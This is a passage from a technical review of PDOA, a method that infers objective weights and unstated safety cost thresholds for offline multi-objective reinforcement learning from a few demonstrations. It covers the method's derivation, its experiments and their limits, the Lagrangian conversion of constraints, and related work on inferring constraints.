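This prior keeps the search away from weights for which the policy had little training. It is harder to defend as a statement about what the user wants, because if most drivers in the dataset drove fast, that does not make a new owner more likely to care about speed.

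Taking logarithms turns the product in Bayes' rule into a sum:

$$\log P(\mathbf{w} \mid \mathcal{B}, \mathcal{D}) \approx \log P(\mathbf{w} \mid \mathcal{D}) + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell_i(\mathbf{w}) + \text{constant}$$

A weight vector scores well if the critic predicts the demonstrations accurately for it, the policy would choose the demonstrated actions, and similar weights were common in the training data. Neural networks compute the scores, so the posterior has no convenient formula. Lin and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian $p$ with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each objective $j$.

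They choose the Gaussian that is closest to the posterior by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, P) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w} \sim p}\left[\log p(\mathbf{w}) - \log P(\mathbf{w} \mid \mathcal{B}, \mathcal{D})\right]$$

The average of $\log p(\mathbf{w})$ is minus the *entropy* $H(p)$, which is larger for wider distributions. Substituting the expression for the posterior, dropping the constant and dividing by $M$ gives most of the loss. The remaining part is a penalty that keeps the means summing to about 1:

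$$\mathcal{L}(\boldsymbol{\mu}, \boldsymbol{\sigma}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w} \sim p}\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell_i(\mathbf{w}) + \frac{\log P(\mathbf{w} \mid \mathcal{D})}{M}\right] - \frac{H(p)}{M} + \eta\left(\lVert \boldsymbol{\mu} \rVert_1 - 1\right)^2$$

The expectation pulls the Gaussian towards weights with high scores, and the entropy term stops it from shrinking to a single point. Both the prior and the entropy are divided by $M$ while the scores are averaged, so more demonstrations reduce the prior's influence and narrow the fitted distribution.

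The Gaussian is a rough fit for weight vectors. It treats each weight as independent, although the weights should sum to 1. With means of 0.5 and standard deviations of 0.1 for two objectives, about 48% of the sampled vectors sum to less than 0.9 or more than 1.1. The networks were not trained on such inputs, and the published algorithm does not rescale the samples. The penalty applies only to the means, and because it uses absolute values, it would allow means of −0.1 and 0.9, though in practice the prior makes negative weights unlikely.

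A Gaussian also has only one peak. Suppose the posterior had two equally high, narrow peaks, at speed weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence strongly penalizes a fitted distribution for covering the improbable weights in between, so the Gaussian would fit only one of the peaks, and which one might depend on its starting point.

### The algorithm

The adaptation step works as follows.

1. Start the Gaussian from the prior.
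2. Draw 64 weight vectors from it.
3. Score all the demonstrated transitions under each of the 64 vectors, and average the results to estimate the loss.
4. Adjust the means and standard deviations by one gradient step.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 1,000 gradient steps.
6. Divide the means by the sum of their absolute values, and give the result to the policy as its weights.

If the final means are 0.63 and 0.42, for example, the policy receives weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Lin and colleagues set the penalty strength $\eta$ to 1 and use the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.05. Each early step can therefore move a mean by about 0.05, so a mean could cross the whole range of weights in roughly 20 steps.

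They also had to change MODF, which normally uses trial runs to set the strength of its behaviour-cloning term. For PDOA, they removed those runs and fixed the strength at 200 for tasks without safety limits.

The algorithm scores 64,000 weight vectors on 128 demonstrated transitions each (the default number), or about 8.2 million combinations. For two objectives, a sweep over 101 evenly spaced weight vectors would need fewer than 13,000. Lin and colleagues ran such a sweep to check that the two scores agree with the target weights. Gradient steps make more sense with many objectives, where a fine sweep would have to cover millions of weight vectors.

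It may seem wasteful to fit a distribution and then use only its mean. Under linear utility, however, the mean is all the learner needs if it wants the highest expected utility. The expected utility of a policy with returns $\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi}] = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w}] \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi}$$

so the best policy under uncertainty is the best policy for the average weights. If the speed weight is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the average is 0.5, for which B is the best policy. B's utility is 6.2 in the first case and 6.8 in the second, an average of 6.5, while A and C both average 5. This also shows why the single peak could be costly. A Gaussian that settled on 0.2 would lead the vehicle to drive like C.

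### Keeping the policy fixed

In PDOA, Lin and colleagues use the demonstrations to update only the distribution over weights, whereas many methods for adapting to new tasks retrain the policy. With two objectives, they fit four numbers, two means and two standard deviations, to 128 transitions. One reason they give for this choice is that adjusting all of a policy network's many thousands of parameters to so few examples could damage behaviour it had already learned. Another is that a distribution over weights lets them build in caution about safety limits.

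Searching over the policy's own weight input can also compensate for some of the policy's errors. Suppose the network learned its trade-offs slightly wrong, so that it drives like B only when the speed weight is 0.75, although B stops being the best policy at 0.667. Entering the correct weight, 0.6, would make the vehicle drive too slowly. PDOA's action score would be higher at 0.75, because that input reproduces the demonstrated driving, even though it is not the driver's true weight. A user who read 0.75 as the driver's values, or gave it to a different policy, would be misled.

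PDOA can only select from behaviour the policy has already learned. If the policy never learned to drive like B, PDOA will still return the weights that best fit demonstrations of B, because it has no step that rejects a poor fit. An average score at the final weights that is much lower than the scores of typical training runs could serve as a warning, but Lin and colleagues do not propose such a test.

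Adaptation also takes time at deployment. Lin and colleagues note that the repeated sampling and gradient updates make the method unsuitable where the system must respond quickly or adapt often. The delay would matter less for a vehicle whose owner shows it a new driving style once a month than for a system that must adjust to a different user every few seconds.

### How quickly the evidence adds up

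Because the scores are logarithms, adding score differences over transitions multiplies the odds between weight vectors. If one weight vector scores 0.1 higher per transition than another, the odds in its favour are $e^{1.6}$, or about 5 to 1, after 16 transitions and $e^{12.8}$, or about 360,000 to 1, after 128.

The same arithmetic determines how narrow the fitted distribution becomes. Suppose the speed weight $w$ is the only unknown and the average score follows $-10(w - 0.8)^2$, so it is highest at 0.8 and falls by 0.1 when the weight is off by 0.1. If the prior is Gaussian with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the posterior is exactly Gaussian, with variance $1/(16 + 20M)$.

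| Transitions | Fitted mean | Fitted standard deviation | Odds of 0.8 over 0.7 from the demonstrations alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.167 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.055 | 5 to 1 |
| 128 | 0.80 | 0.020 | 360,000 to 1 |

These figures are valid only if every transition is independent evidence. In the experiments, Lin and colleagues drew the 128 transitions at random from only two recorded runs. A D4MORL run has at most 500 steps, so they used at least one step in eight. Steps that close together show nearly the same situation, and all steps from one run share whatever was unusual about it. If a driver was held up behind a lorry for most of a trip, most transitions from that trip make the driver look more patient.

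Even a weak correlation between transitions from the same run greatly reduces the information they provide. If every pair of $m$ measurements from one run has correlation $\rho$, the measurements contain about as much information about an average as $m / (1 + (m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With 64 transitions from each of two runs and a correlation of 0.1, the 128 transitions are equivalent to about 17.5 independent ones. The odds of 360,000 to 1 fall to about 6 to 1, and the standard deviation in the example should be about 0.052 instead of 0.020. The same number of transitions drawn from 20 runs would be equivalent to about 83 independent ones. Someone collecting demonstrations should therefore spread the transitions over many runs.

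More transitions from the same runs also cannot remove an error those runs share. For each target, the researchers used the runs whose recorded weights were closest to it. If the target speed weight were 0.80 and the two closest runs used 0.78 and 0.79, more transitions would make PDOA more confident in an answer near 0.785.

Correlation makes the fitted spread too narrow, but the choice of score can make it too wide. The action score has the same form as the log-probability of a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 0.71 in each action dimension. This is wide if actions range from −1 to 1, so the score may understate how much an action reveals. The TD score with $\delta = 0.01$ corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7.1 in each objective's value, and doubling $\delta$ would double the TD score's contribution to the evidence. The fitted standard deviations could therefore be too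 small or too large, and should not be read as calibrated measures of confidence.

For tasks without safety limits, a wrong spread does little direct harm because the policy receives only the normalised mean. Overcounting gives the prior too little influence, but in the example above, treating the 128 transitions as 17.5 would change the mean only from 0.80 to 0.79. The spread matters more for tasks with safety limits, where PDOA uses it to decide how far to raise the weights on safety.

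## How well the inferred weights match the intended ones

Lin and colleagues tested PDOA on five D4MORL tasks with two objectives each: HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Swimmer, Hopper and Ant. The benchmark records the weights used for every run, so the researchers could hide the target weights from the method and compare the weights it inferred with them.

### Targets and demonstrations

The targets were weight vectors in steps of 0.01, at most 101 per task. Lin and colleagues left out any outside the range in the data. *[Re] FairDICE* (2026), a reproduction study of a different offline method, includes plots of the recorded weights that show this range varies between tasks.

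For each target, the team randomly drew 128 transitions from the two expert runs whose recorded weights were closest to it, and kept both runs out of the training data. PDOA inferred weights from these transitions and passed them to its policy. The team ran the policy five times in the simulator to measure its returns, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

The experiments used expert training data in one version and amateur data in the other, but the demonstrations always came from expert runs. The amateur version is closer to how someone might use PDOA in practice, with a large mediocre dataset and a few good demonstrations. However, it doesn't test learning from amateur data alone, because the MORvS policy needs a target return, and the regression that supplied it used expert data in both versions.

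The main measure is average utility:

$$U = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{\mathbf{w}^* \in \mathcal{T}} \mathbf{w}^* \cdot \mathbf{R}(\pi_{\mathbf{w}^*})$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of targets and $\mathbf{R}(\pi_{\mathbf{w}^*})$ is the average return vector of the policy the method produced for target $\mathbf{w}^*$. The formula uses the true weights, so a policy that suits the wrong weights lowers the score.

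Lin and colleagues also report hypervolume, which does not take the targets into account. Luck can also raise it, because each target gets only five runs and a policy that happens to do well in them can extend the Pareto front. They decided against a third common measure, sparsity, which scores how densely the policies fill the front. It would favour a method whose policies all behave alike.

### The baselines

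Two baselines were given the demonstrations but not the target weights. *BC-Finetune* trains one policy to imitate the whole training set, then trains it for another 1,000 gradient steps on the demonstrations.

*Prompt-MODT* uses a transformer that takes a demonstration as a prompt and adapts to it without gradient steps. For training, Lin and colleagues divided the runs into separate tasks according to their recorded weights, with a new task every 0.05. The prompt is 128 consecutive steps rather than 128 scattered transitions. The transformer also needs an initial return to aim for, which comes from a regression that predicts returns from weights. Lin and colleagues do not explain which weights they gave this regression, although Prompt-MODT should not have access to the target weights.

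The remaining baselines were MODF and MORvS with the true target weights as input. They show how well the underlying policies perform when the weights don't have to be inferred. The charts mark the better of the two on each task, so both versions of PDOA are compared with the stronger policy.

Even the stronger policy is not the best MODF can do, because Lin and colleagues removed MODF's trial runs for these experiments. If PDOA matches the baseline, inferring the weights reduced performance only slightly, but the policy may still perform worse than the original MODF.

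### Utility, hypervolume and agreement

Lin and colleagues present the results as charts without a table of values, so the exact gaps between methods are unclear. On the amateur data, they report that PDOA did better overall than BC-Finetune and Prompt-MODT on both measures and matched the policies that received the true weights. On the expert data, they describe its utility and hypervolume only as "competitive" overall, though its Pareto front was again broader.

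In the paper's plots, the inferred weights followed the true ones closely on both kinds of data. On the amateur data, the agreement was stronger with MODF than with MORvS. The paper reports no average error or correlation, but the plots are still the most direct evidence that PDOA infers the trade-off from the demonstrations, because they would show a flat line if it always output 0.5.

Utility is weaker evidence because a method can score well on it without inferring anything. A delivery vehicle that ignores the demonstrations and always drives like B has an average utility of 6.5 over evenly spread targets, which is 84% of the 7.73 it would get by picking the best policy for each target. The researchers report no comparison with the same PDOA policy given fixed weights of 0.5 and 0.5 for every target, which would have measured what the inference adds.

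### Why the baselines varied so little

BC-Finetune's policies clustered around its starting policy, whatever the target. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of changing a policy's trade-off with so few examples. Imitating a mixed dataset tends to average its trade-offs, and fine-tuning on the demonstrations corrects this average only in the situations they cover. For example, a vehicle that learned to set its accelerator to 0.6 might slow down on the roads in the demonstrations but keep the 0.6 setting elsewhere.

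Fine-tuning did improve the policy of Yang and colleagues on most tasks. Their policy already took weights as an input, and they updated only the transformer that generates the plans, so that the network would not forget what it had learned. BC-Finetune may have done badly because it started from a policy that had never learned to vary its trade-off.

Lin and colleagues attribute Prompt-MODT's problems to the way it divides the data into tasks. Narrow weight intervals leave too little data for each task, while wide ones put several kinds of behaviour in the same task. For instance, one task for the delivery vehicle might cover speed weights from 0.65 to 0.70, although the best policy switches from B to A at 0.667. If training pairs each run with a prompt from the same task, the transformer would sometimes be trained on a run from A after a prompt from B, and would learn to rely less on the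 difference between them.

PDOA differs from both baselines in two ways: it has a policy trained for many trade-offs and a method for inferring weights. The comparison can't show how much each one contributes because Lin and colleagues did not test DWPI, or any other way of inferring weights, with the same policy.

It would also be worth comparing PDOA with a very simple baseline that finds the training runs whose average rewards per step are closest to those in the demonstrations and copies their recorded weights. This baseline would need no critic or gradient steps. If it did as well as PDOA, the results on these tasks would give little reason to prefer PDOA.

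### Fewer transitions

Lin and colleagues repeated some of the tests with smaller demonstration sets, using the MODF version. Average utility and hypervolume improved as the number of transitions grew, but they report that the policies were still sufficiently diverse with only 16 transitions. Diversity is a weaker requirement than matching each target, and it is unclear how much utility was lost with the smaller set because the values are not printed.

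Sixteen transitions might be enough partly because transitions from the same run contain overlapping information. If the correlation between them is 0.1, 16 transitions from two runs contain about as much information as 9.4 independent ones, compared with 17.5 for all 128. Using one eighth of the transitions would then lose less than half of the information.

By the same calculation, 16 transitions from 16 different runs would be nearly as useful as 128 transitions from two runs, but the researchers don't report any test that varies the number of runs.

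### Checking the two scores

In an appendix, Lin and colleagues calculate PDOA's TD score and action score for closely spaced weights across the whole range. Both scores are highest near the target weights.

This is reassuring about the TD score in particular, since it is useful only if the critic's errors contain information about the weights.

The peaks don't show that PDOA needs the TD score. Suppose moving the weight 0.1 away from the target lowers the action score by 0.1 and the TD score by only 0.001. Both scores peak at the target, but removing the TD score would hardly change the inferred weight. The paper doesn't test the MODF version without the TD score. The MORvS version doesn't use the TD score, and its inferred weights matched the true ones less closely, but it also uses a different policy, so either difference could be responsible.

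### What made the test easy

The demonstrators in these experiments were software policies, not people. *FairDICE* (2025), which introduced the method examined in the reproduction study, describes D4MORL's experts as policies trained with PGMORL, a multi-objective learning algorithm. The expert training data come from the same policies, so when PDOA trains on these data, it has probably seen many other runs by the policy that later serves as the demonstrator.

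The amateur data are less favourable, but they still come from the same policies with noise added to their actions. A human driver could differ from the training data in ways unrelated to the trade-off, such as braking late or taking corners badly. PDOA might then choose whichever weights best reproduce the late braking. These experiments do not measure how large that error would be.

The number of policies behind the demonstrations also limits how precisely the inferred weights can match the intended ones. The Ant data come from only about 70 policies. If the targets cover most of the range in steps of 0.01, some of them must share a policy, and no method could distinguish those targets from behaviour alone.

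The demonstrators' objectives were linear by construction. Each policy was a good fit for some weighted sum of the rewards, so there were always suitable weights for PDOA to infer. De las Heras Molins and colleagues call linear weights "ubiquitous" in the field despite their limitations, and give their simplicity and ease of interpretation as reasons for using them.

With two objectives whose weights sum to 1, a method has only one number to infer. If the intended weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, always answering 0.5 would give an average error of 0.25, so even a fairly crude method could do better. Lin and colleagues did not include D4MORL's three-objective version of Hopper, and their only experiments with a third objective treat it as a safety cost.

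PDOA's training used the exact weights that the benchmark recorded for each run, but few real datasets have such labels. Li and colleagues doubt that people could supply them, because people's preferences are often vague or change over time. Users don't have to state weights when PDOA is deployed, but someone still has to supply or estimate them for the training data. Errors in those labels would affect both the policy and the prior, and the tests without safety limits do not measure this effect.

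### The delay at deployment

PDOA and BC-Finetune both take 1,000 gradient steps for each new target, but BC-Finetune's steps require less computation because it does not score weight vectors. Prompt-MODT only has to process the prompt.

Lin and colleagues state that training and testing took no more than ten hours in total on one Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, but they do not report how long one adaptation takes. If the ten hours cover one task with 101 targets, each adaptation took less than six minutes, and probably much less, since the total also includes training the policy and running it in the simulator.

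The wait comes only once per target. After that, the weights are fixed and the policy chooses actions at its usual speed.

### Later comparisons

Lin and colleagues presented PDOA at NeurIPS in 2024, and the evidence for it so far comes from their own team. No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to have reproduced the results or reported a numerical comparison with PDOA, though a comparison inside a paper on another subject would be easy to miss.

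*BECON* (2026) addresses a related problem in which the true trade-off is also hidden. The agent receives stated weights and a safety budget, but both may be inaccurate and may drift over time. For example, an owner might enter a speed weight of 0.7 when 0.6 would match what they want. PDOA receives no stated weights and relies entirely on the demonstrations.

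## Inferring safety limits that nobody stated

Some objectives have a limit. The owner of the delivery vehicle may accept some driving through pedestrian areas, as long as the total on a trip stays below some limit. If each step in a pedestrian area has a cost of 1, this limit is a *safety threshold*, the highest total cost that a policy may incur. An owner who cannot specify the threshold may still be able to pick out a few acceptable trips.

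Lin and colleagues extend PDOA to this situation. The training data and the demonstrations record the cost of every step, which shows what counts as unsafe, but nobody supplies the threshold. PDOA treats low cost as one more objective and infers its weight along with those of the other objectives.

### Turning a threshold into a weight

Let $R(\pi)$ be a policy's utility under the target weights, $C(\pi)$ its expected total cost and $\beta$ the threshold. The task is

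$$\max_{\pi} R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le \beta$$

The *Lagrangian* replaces the limit with a price $\lambda \ge 0$. A policy pays this price for each unit of cost above the threshold and gets it back for each unit below:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = R(\pi) - \lambda\left(C(\pi) - \beta\right)$$

A policy that stays within the threshold pays nothing and may get a refund, so its Lagrangian is at least as high as its utility. Whatever the price, the highest Lagrangian of any policy is therefore an upper bound on the best permitted utility. The *dual problem* looks for the price that makes this bound as low as possible:

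$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; L(\pi, \lambda)$$

The *Lagrange multiplier*, $\lambda^*$, is the penalty weight that gives the lowest upper bound on achievable utility. In many optimization problems, even this bound is higher than any feasible solution can reach. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that it is exact in reinforcement learning if rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within every limit. Their proof uses the fact that policies can be mixed: given the best policies for a strict threshold and a loose one, there is a policy whose returns and costs are any chosen weighted average of theirs. A threshold halfway between the two therefore allows at least the average of their utilities, which is enough to make the bound exact.

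Once $\lambda^*$ is fixed, $\lambda^*\beta$ is the same for every policy and can be dropped. What remains is $R(\pi) - \lambda^* C(\pi)$, an ordinary weighted sum with negative cost as an additional objective. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives the extended weight vector

$$\tilde{\mathbf{w}} = \frac{(\mathbf{w}^*, \lambda^*)}{1 + \lambda^*}$$

For example, target weights of 0.7 and 0.3 with a multiplier of 0.25 become 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20. Solving the dual problem for $\lambda^*$ would require the threshold. PDOA doesn't need the threshold because it fits its distribution over weights, with one extra weight for each cost, to the demonstrations.

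### Thresholds that weights cannot distinguish

Lin and colleagues write that the constrained problem is "uniquely equivalent" to finding the best policy for the extended weights, but this is not true in general. Suppose the vehicle has two policies, and the cost threshold is 25. P earns a utility of 10 at a cost of 40, and Q earns 6 at a cost of 10. The best permitted choice is to use each policy for half the runs, which earns an average utility of 8 at an average cost of 25.

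The Lagrangians are

$$L(P, \lambda) = 10 - 15\lambda, \qquad L(Q, \lambda) = 6 + 15\lambda$$

The maximum of the two lines is smallest where they cross, at $\lambda^* = 4/30$, where it equals 8. This agrees with the theorem, since 8 is also the best permitted utility. But at this multiplier, P's weighted sum, $10 - 40 \times 4/30$, and Q's, $6 - 10 \times 4/30$, both equal about 4.67, so every mixture of P and Q has this same weighted sum. An algorithm that maximises the weighted sum may therefore return P, whose cost is 40.

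The multiplier also stays the same when the threshold changes.

| Threshold | Share of runs using P | Best permitted utility | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 3% | 6.13 | 0.133 |
| 25 | 50% | 8.00 | 0.133 |
| 39 | 97% | 9.87 | 0.133 |
| 45 | 100% | 10.00 | 0 |

Every threshold strictly between 10 and 40 gives the same extended weights, about 0.882 on utility and 0.118 on low cost. Even if PDOA inferred these weights perfectly, we could not tell from them whether the owner's threshold is 11 or 39. The threshold also limits only the average cost across runs. With a threshold of 25, half the runs of the permitted mixture have a cost of 40, which may not be what an owner means by a safety limit.

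*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), published by the same four researchers two years after the zero-gap theorem, gives a similar example. An agent moves between a central region and two outer ones. It must spend at least a third of its time in each outer region and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. Choosing at random between the two available moves at every step solves the task. However, an agent that maximises the weighted sum spends half its time in the centre if both multipliers are below 1, which leaves too little for the outer regions. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in the corresponding outer region forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy has the same weighted sum.

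Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the best permitted policies always maximise the weighted sum at $\lambda^*$, but other policies may too. The conversion works when only one policy maximises it. They expect ties to be common, because every weighted sum has a best policy that never randomises, while tasks with limits often require random choices.

Their remedy is to keep adjusting the multiplier while the agent runs. In the vehicle example, the multiplier would rise after runs of P and fall after runs of Q, so the vehicle would alternate between them and its average cost would settle near 25. PDOA cannot use this remedy directly, because the adjustment requires knowing whether the cost so far is above or below the threshold. The average cost in the demonstrations might substitute for the threshold, though Lin and colleagues did not test this. If the demonstrator's average cost is within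 the threshold, it is a safe target, though possibly stricter than necessary.

The problem is less serious when the trade-off between utility and cost is curved. Suppose the best utility available at cost $C$ is $2\sqrt{C}$. A threshold of 16 then has a multiplier of 0.25, and a threshold of 25 has a multiplier of 0.2. Each multiplier has only one best point on the curve, so weights can distinguish these thresholds. Lin and colleagues' checks of PDOA's scores suggest that weights could do this in their tasks, because the best-fitting weight on cost fell as the threshold became looser.

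The way they label the training data may also have helped. They replace each run's cost with its saving relative to the costliest run, then estimate the weights by normalising the returns. If P is the costliest policy, a run with a utility of 8 and a cost of 25 saves 15, so its estimated weights are $(8, 15)/23$, or about (0.35, 0.65), far from the correct (0.882, 0.118). But P's estimated weights are (1, 0) and Q's are about (0.17, 0.83), so the labels separate runs with different costs even where the correct weights are identical. The behaviour-cloning term trains the policy to imitate the runs that go with each label, so it may learn to produce intermediate costs that exact maximisation of the weighted sum would not favour.

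### Raising the weight on cost

On the curved trade-off, an owner with a threshold of 25 needs a multiplier of 0.2. If the estimate is 0.18, the best policy has a cost of about 30.9, which exceeds the threshold. If the estimate is 0.22, the cost is about 20.7 and the utility is 9.1 instead of 10. An estimate that is too high loses some utility, but one that is too low makes the vehicle unsafe.

PDOA therefore deliberately raises the weight on cost. Its fitted distribution has a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each weight. For the objectives without limits, PDOA uses the mean. For each cost, it discards the lowest part of the distribution and averages the rest, a calculation known as conditional value at risk. With a normal distribution, this gives

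$$b_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i\, \frac{\varphi\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\right)}{\alpha}$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution and $\alpha$ is the share of the distribution that remains. If $\alpha$ is 1, nothing is discarded and the estimate is the mean. Lin and colleagues set it to 0.7 for tasks with safety costs, which adds about 0.497 standard deviations. A setting of 0.5 would add about 0.80, and 0.1 would add about 1.75.

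Suppose the fitted means are 0.5 for speed, 0.2 for energy saved and 0.3 for low cost, and the standard deviation for low cost is 0.1. The cost weight rises to about 0.350. After PDOA rescales the weights to sum to 1, they are about (0.476, 0.191, 0.333). The speed weight is still 2.5 times the energy weight, but the cost weight has grown by about 17% relative to both.

More demonstrations make the fitted distribution narrower, so PDOA becomes less cautious. This is justified only if the distribution's spread is a fair measure of the uncertainty. The spread can be too small when all the transitions come from two runs, as they did in the experiments. Using the earlier standard deviations, 0.020 as fitted and 0.052 after allowing for correlation, the added margin would be about 0.010 when it should be 0.026.

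In the P and Q example, a correct estimate plus any margin makes Q the best policy. The vehicle is then safe, but it earns a utility of 6 even if the owner would have accepted a policy with a cost of 39 and a utility of 9.87. The margin also cannot correct a large underestimate. For example, with an estimated cost weight of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the adjusted weight is about 0.109, which is still below 0.118, so the vehicle chooses P.

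### Tests with one objective and one cost

Lin and colleagues tested the extension on eight tasks from DSRL, a collection of datasets for offline learning with safety costs. Four simulated agents (a ball, a car, a drone and an ant) each had two tasks, running and circling. They earned rewards for moving towards a target or completing circuits quickly, and incurred costs in risky areas. The data came from policies trained under various safety thresholds.

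For each task, the team chose six evenly spaced cost thresholds. As demonstrations for each threshold, they used 128 transitions from the two highest-reward runs whose total cost was below it. PDOA did not receive the threshold, but the team needed it to select the demonstrations. The highest-reward run below a threshold will often use most of the permitted cost, so it is quite informative about the threshold. Trips by a very careful driver, who incurs a cost of 5 when 25 is allowed, would be less informative.

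The main comparison was with the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), a sequence model that receives the threshold as an input. The results are again shown in charts without a table of values. According to Lin and colleagues, PDOA with the diffusion policy, MODF, came close to CDT's safety and earned similar or higher rewards. But CDT uses a different training algorithm, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having to infer the limit. Comparing against a version of MODF that received the best extended weights would have been more direct.

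PDOA did not always stay within the threshold. Lin and colleagues describe it as "relatively safe" and report that under very tight thresholds it either complied or had few violations. Each policy's cost was an average over five runs, so a policy could count as safe even if some runs exceeded the threshold.

The MORvS version did badly. The regression that supplies its target returns had expert data to learn from in D4MORL, but many of the runs in DSRL are poor. Lin and colleagues therefore fitted it only to runs that no other run dominated by more than a 5% tolerance, but they still attribute the failure to inaccurate predictions. Correct weights do not help if the regression predicts a reward that is unattainable at the given cost.

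BC-Finetune and Prompt-MODT broke the limits in most environments. Neither method treats cost differently from anything else in the demonstrations, and their policies again did not vary enough, in this case to meet six different thresholds.

PDOA produced safe policies with as few as 16 transitions, though more demonstrations led to higher rewards. Greater caution reduced violations and eventually eliminated them in the tasks the team examined. But someone deploying PDOA would struggle to choose the right amount of caution, because checking whether a setting prevents violations requires knowing the threshold and measuring the policy's cost. PDOA is meant for situations where they can do neither.

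### Tests with two objectives and a speed limit

To test both kinds of inference together, Lin and colleagues added a speed limit to four of the simulated robots (Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer). Each robot kept its two objectives, such as speed and energy saved. A threshold set the number of steps in a run on which the robot could exceed the speed limit. The thresholds ranged from 10 to 250, or from 10 to 200 for Swimmer.

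The team trained a separate policy for each of six weight vectors, ranging from equal weights to all the weight on the first objective. They varied the threshold during training and used everything the policies did in that time as the dataset. Six thresholds for each weight vector gave 36 targets per task. For each target, the demonstrations came from the two best runs that stayed within the threshold by the policy with the matching weights.

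The team ran MODF in the simulator with closely spaced extended weights and used the best results as the benchmark. PDOA with MODF came close to this benchmark in utility and hypervolume, again with few violations. For each threshold, the charts show the highest cost over all the weight vectors, so one unsafe policy is visible even if the average cost is low. BC-Finetune and Prompt-MODT had low hypervolumes in most environments, and their costs depended only weakly on the threshold.

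These tests are harder than those with a single objective because PDOA has to infer two independent numbers instead of one. However, they cover only half the range of trade-offs, since the first objective always had a weight of at least 0.5 relative to the second.

### Discovering what is forbidden

PDOA can infer how strictly to limit a cost only because the data record that cost. If nobody had recorded time in pedestrian areas, PDOA could not infer a limit on it. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* addresses the harder problem of inferring the constraints themselves. The learner usually knows the reward and looks for places where the expert could have earned more reward but did not.

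*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a method in which the learner trains a policy to maximise the known reward, then finds the constraint that best separates the states this policy visits from those the expert visits. It trains a new policy under that constraint and repeats these steps. For example, if the learner's vehicle takes a shortcut through a park and the expert never does, the next constraint will probably rule out the park. Each round requires training another policy, as in the search methods for inferring weights.

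The expert's behaviour may fit many sets of constraints. A rule against entering the park would explain the expert's route, but so would a rule against entering any street the expert did not use. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) explains that methods of this kind therefore look for the smallest set that makes the demonstrations most likely. Checking every combination of possible constraints would take too long, so these methods may add constraints one at a time. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) is another recent paper on the problem.

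The case most relevant to weights is that of several experts who want different things but follow the same rules. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, infer the shared rules and the weights of each type of expert together. One driver who avoids the park may dislike it, but a prohibition becomes a more plausible explanation if drivers with different preferences, some for quick routes, some for scenic ones and some for cheap ones, all avoid it.

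Their method, MOCI, assumes that the learner knows how the environment responds to actions and how many types of expert there are, but not which expert produced which run. It also assumes that constraints are states nobody may enter. Among the permitted runs, an expert of type $k$ chooses a run $\tau$ with probability

$$P(\tau \mid k) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{R}(\tau)}}{Z_k}$$

where $\mathbf{R}(\tau)$ contains the run's totals for each feature and $Z_k$ is the sum of the numerator over all permitted runs. Better runs are more likely, but the expert does not have to be perfect. The weights here may be negative, unlike the weights in PDOA.

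MOCI repeats three steps. It estimates the probability that each run came from each type of expert, adjusts each type's weights to fit the runs that probably belong to it, and looks for forbidden states among those that no expert visited. Forbidding such a state removes runs from $Z_k$, which makes the observed runs more likely. MOCI forbids the state that raises the average log-likelihood the most, and stops when the gain falls below a set threshold.

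Suppose there are ten equally good routes and four go through a park. If nobody takes those four, forbidding the park raises the probability of each remaining route from 1/10 to 1/6, a gain of about 0.51 in log-likelihood per run. With a stopping level of 0.05, which the researchers use in one of their tests, MOCI would forbid the park. This is reasonable after 20 runs, since drivers choosing freely would all avoid the park by chance only about once in 27,000 cases.

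But if the park is open and only one of the ten routes uses a certain alley, 20 drivers have about a 12% chance of all missing it. Forbidding the alley would give a gain of about 0.11, so MOCI would forbid it too. MOCI averages the gain over runs, so the gain would be the same if 2,000 drivers had avoided the alley, even though that would be much stronger evidence of a rule.

Shah and colleagues tested MOCI on small grids with grass, rocks, ordinary ground and forbidden water. They gave it 20 unlabelled runs, ten from an expert who preferred grass and ten from one who preferred rocks. It correctly marked the water as forbidden and recovered the experts' opposite preferences, but it also marked several ordinary tiles as forbidden because neither expert had stepped on them. These errors were more common with very few demonstrations, and slightly more common on larger grids with the same 20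 runs.

On a five-by-five grid, MOCI's mean squared error in identifying constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. If each tile is either allowed or forbidden, an error of 0.027 corresponds to less than one wrong tile out of 25, and 0.25 to about six.

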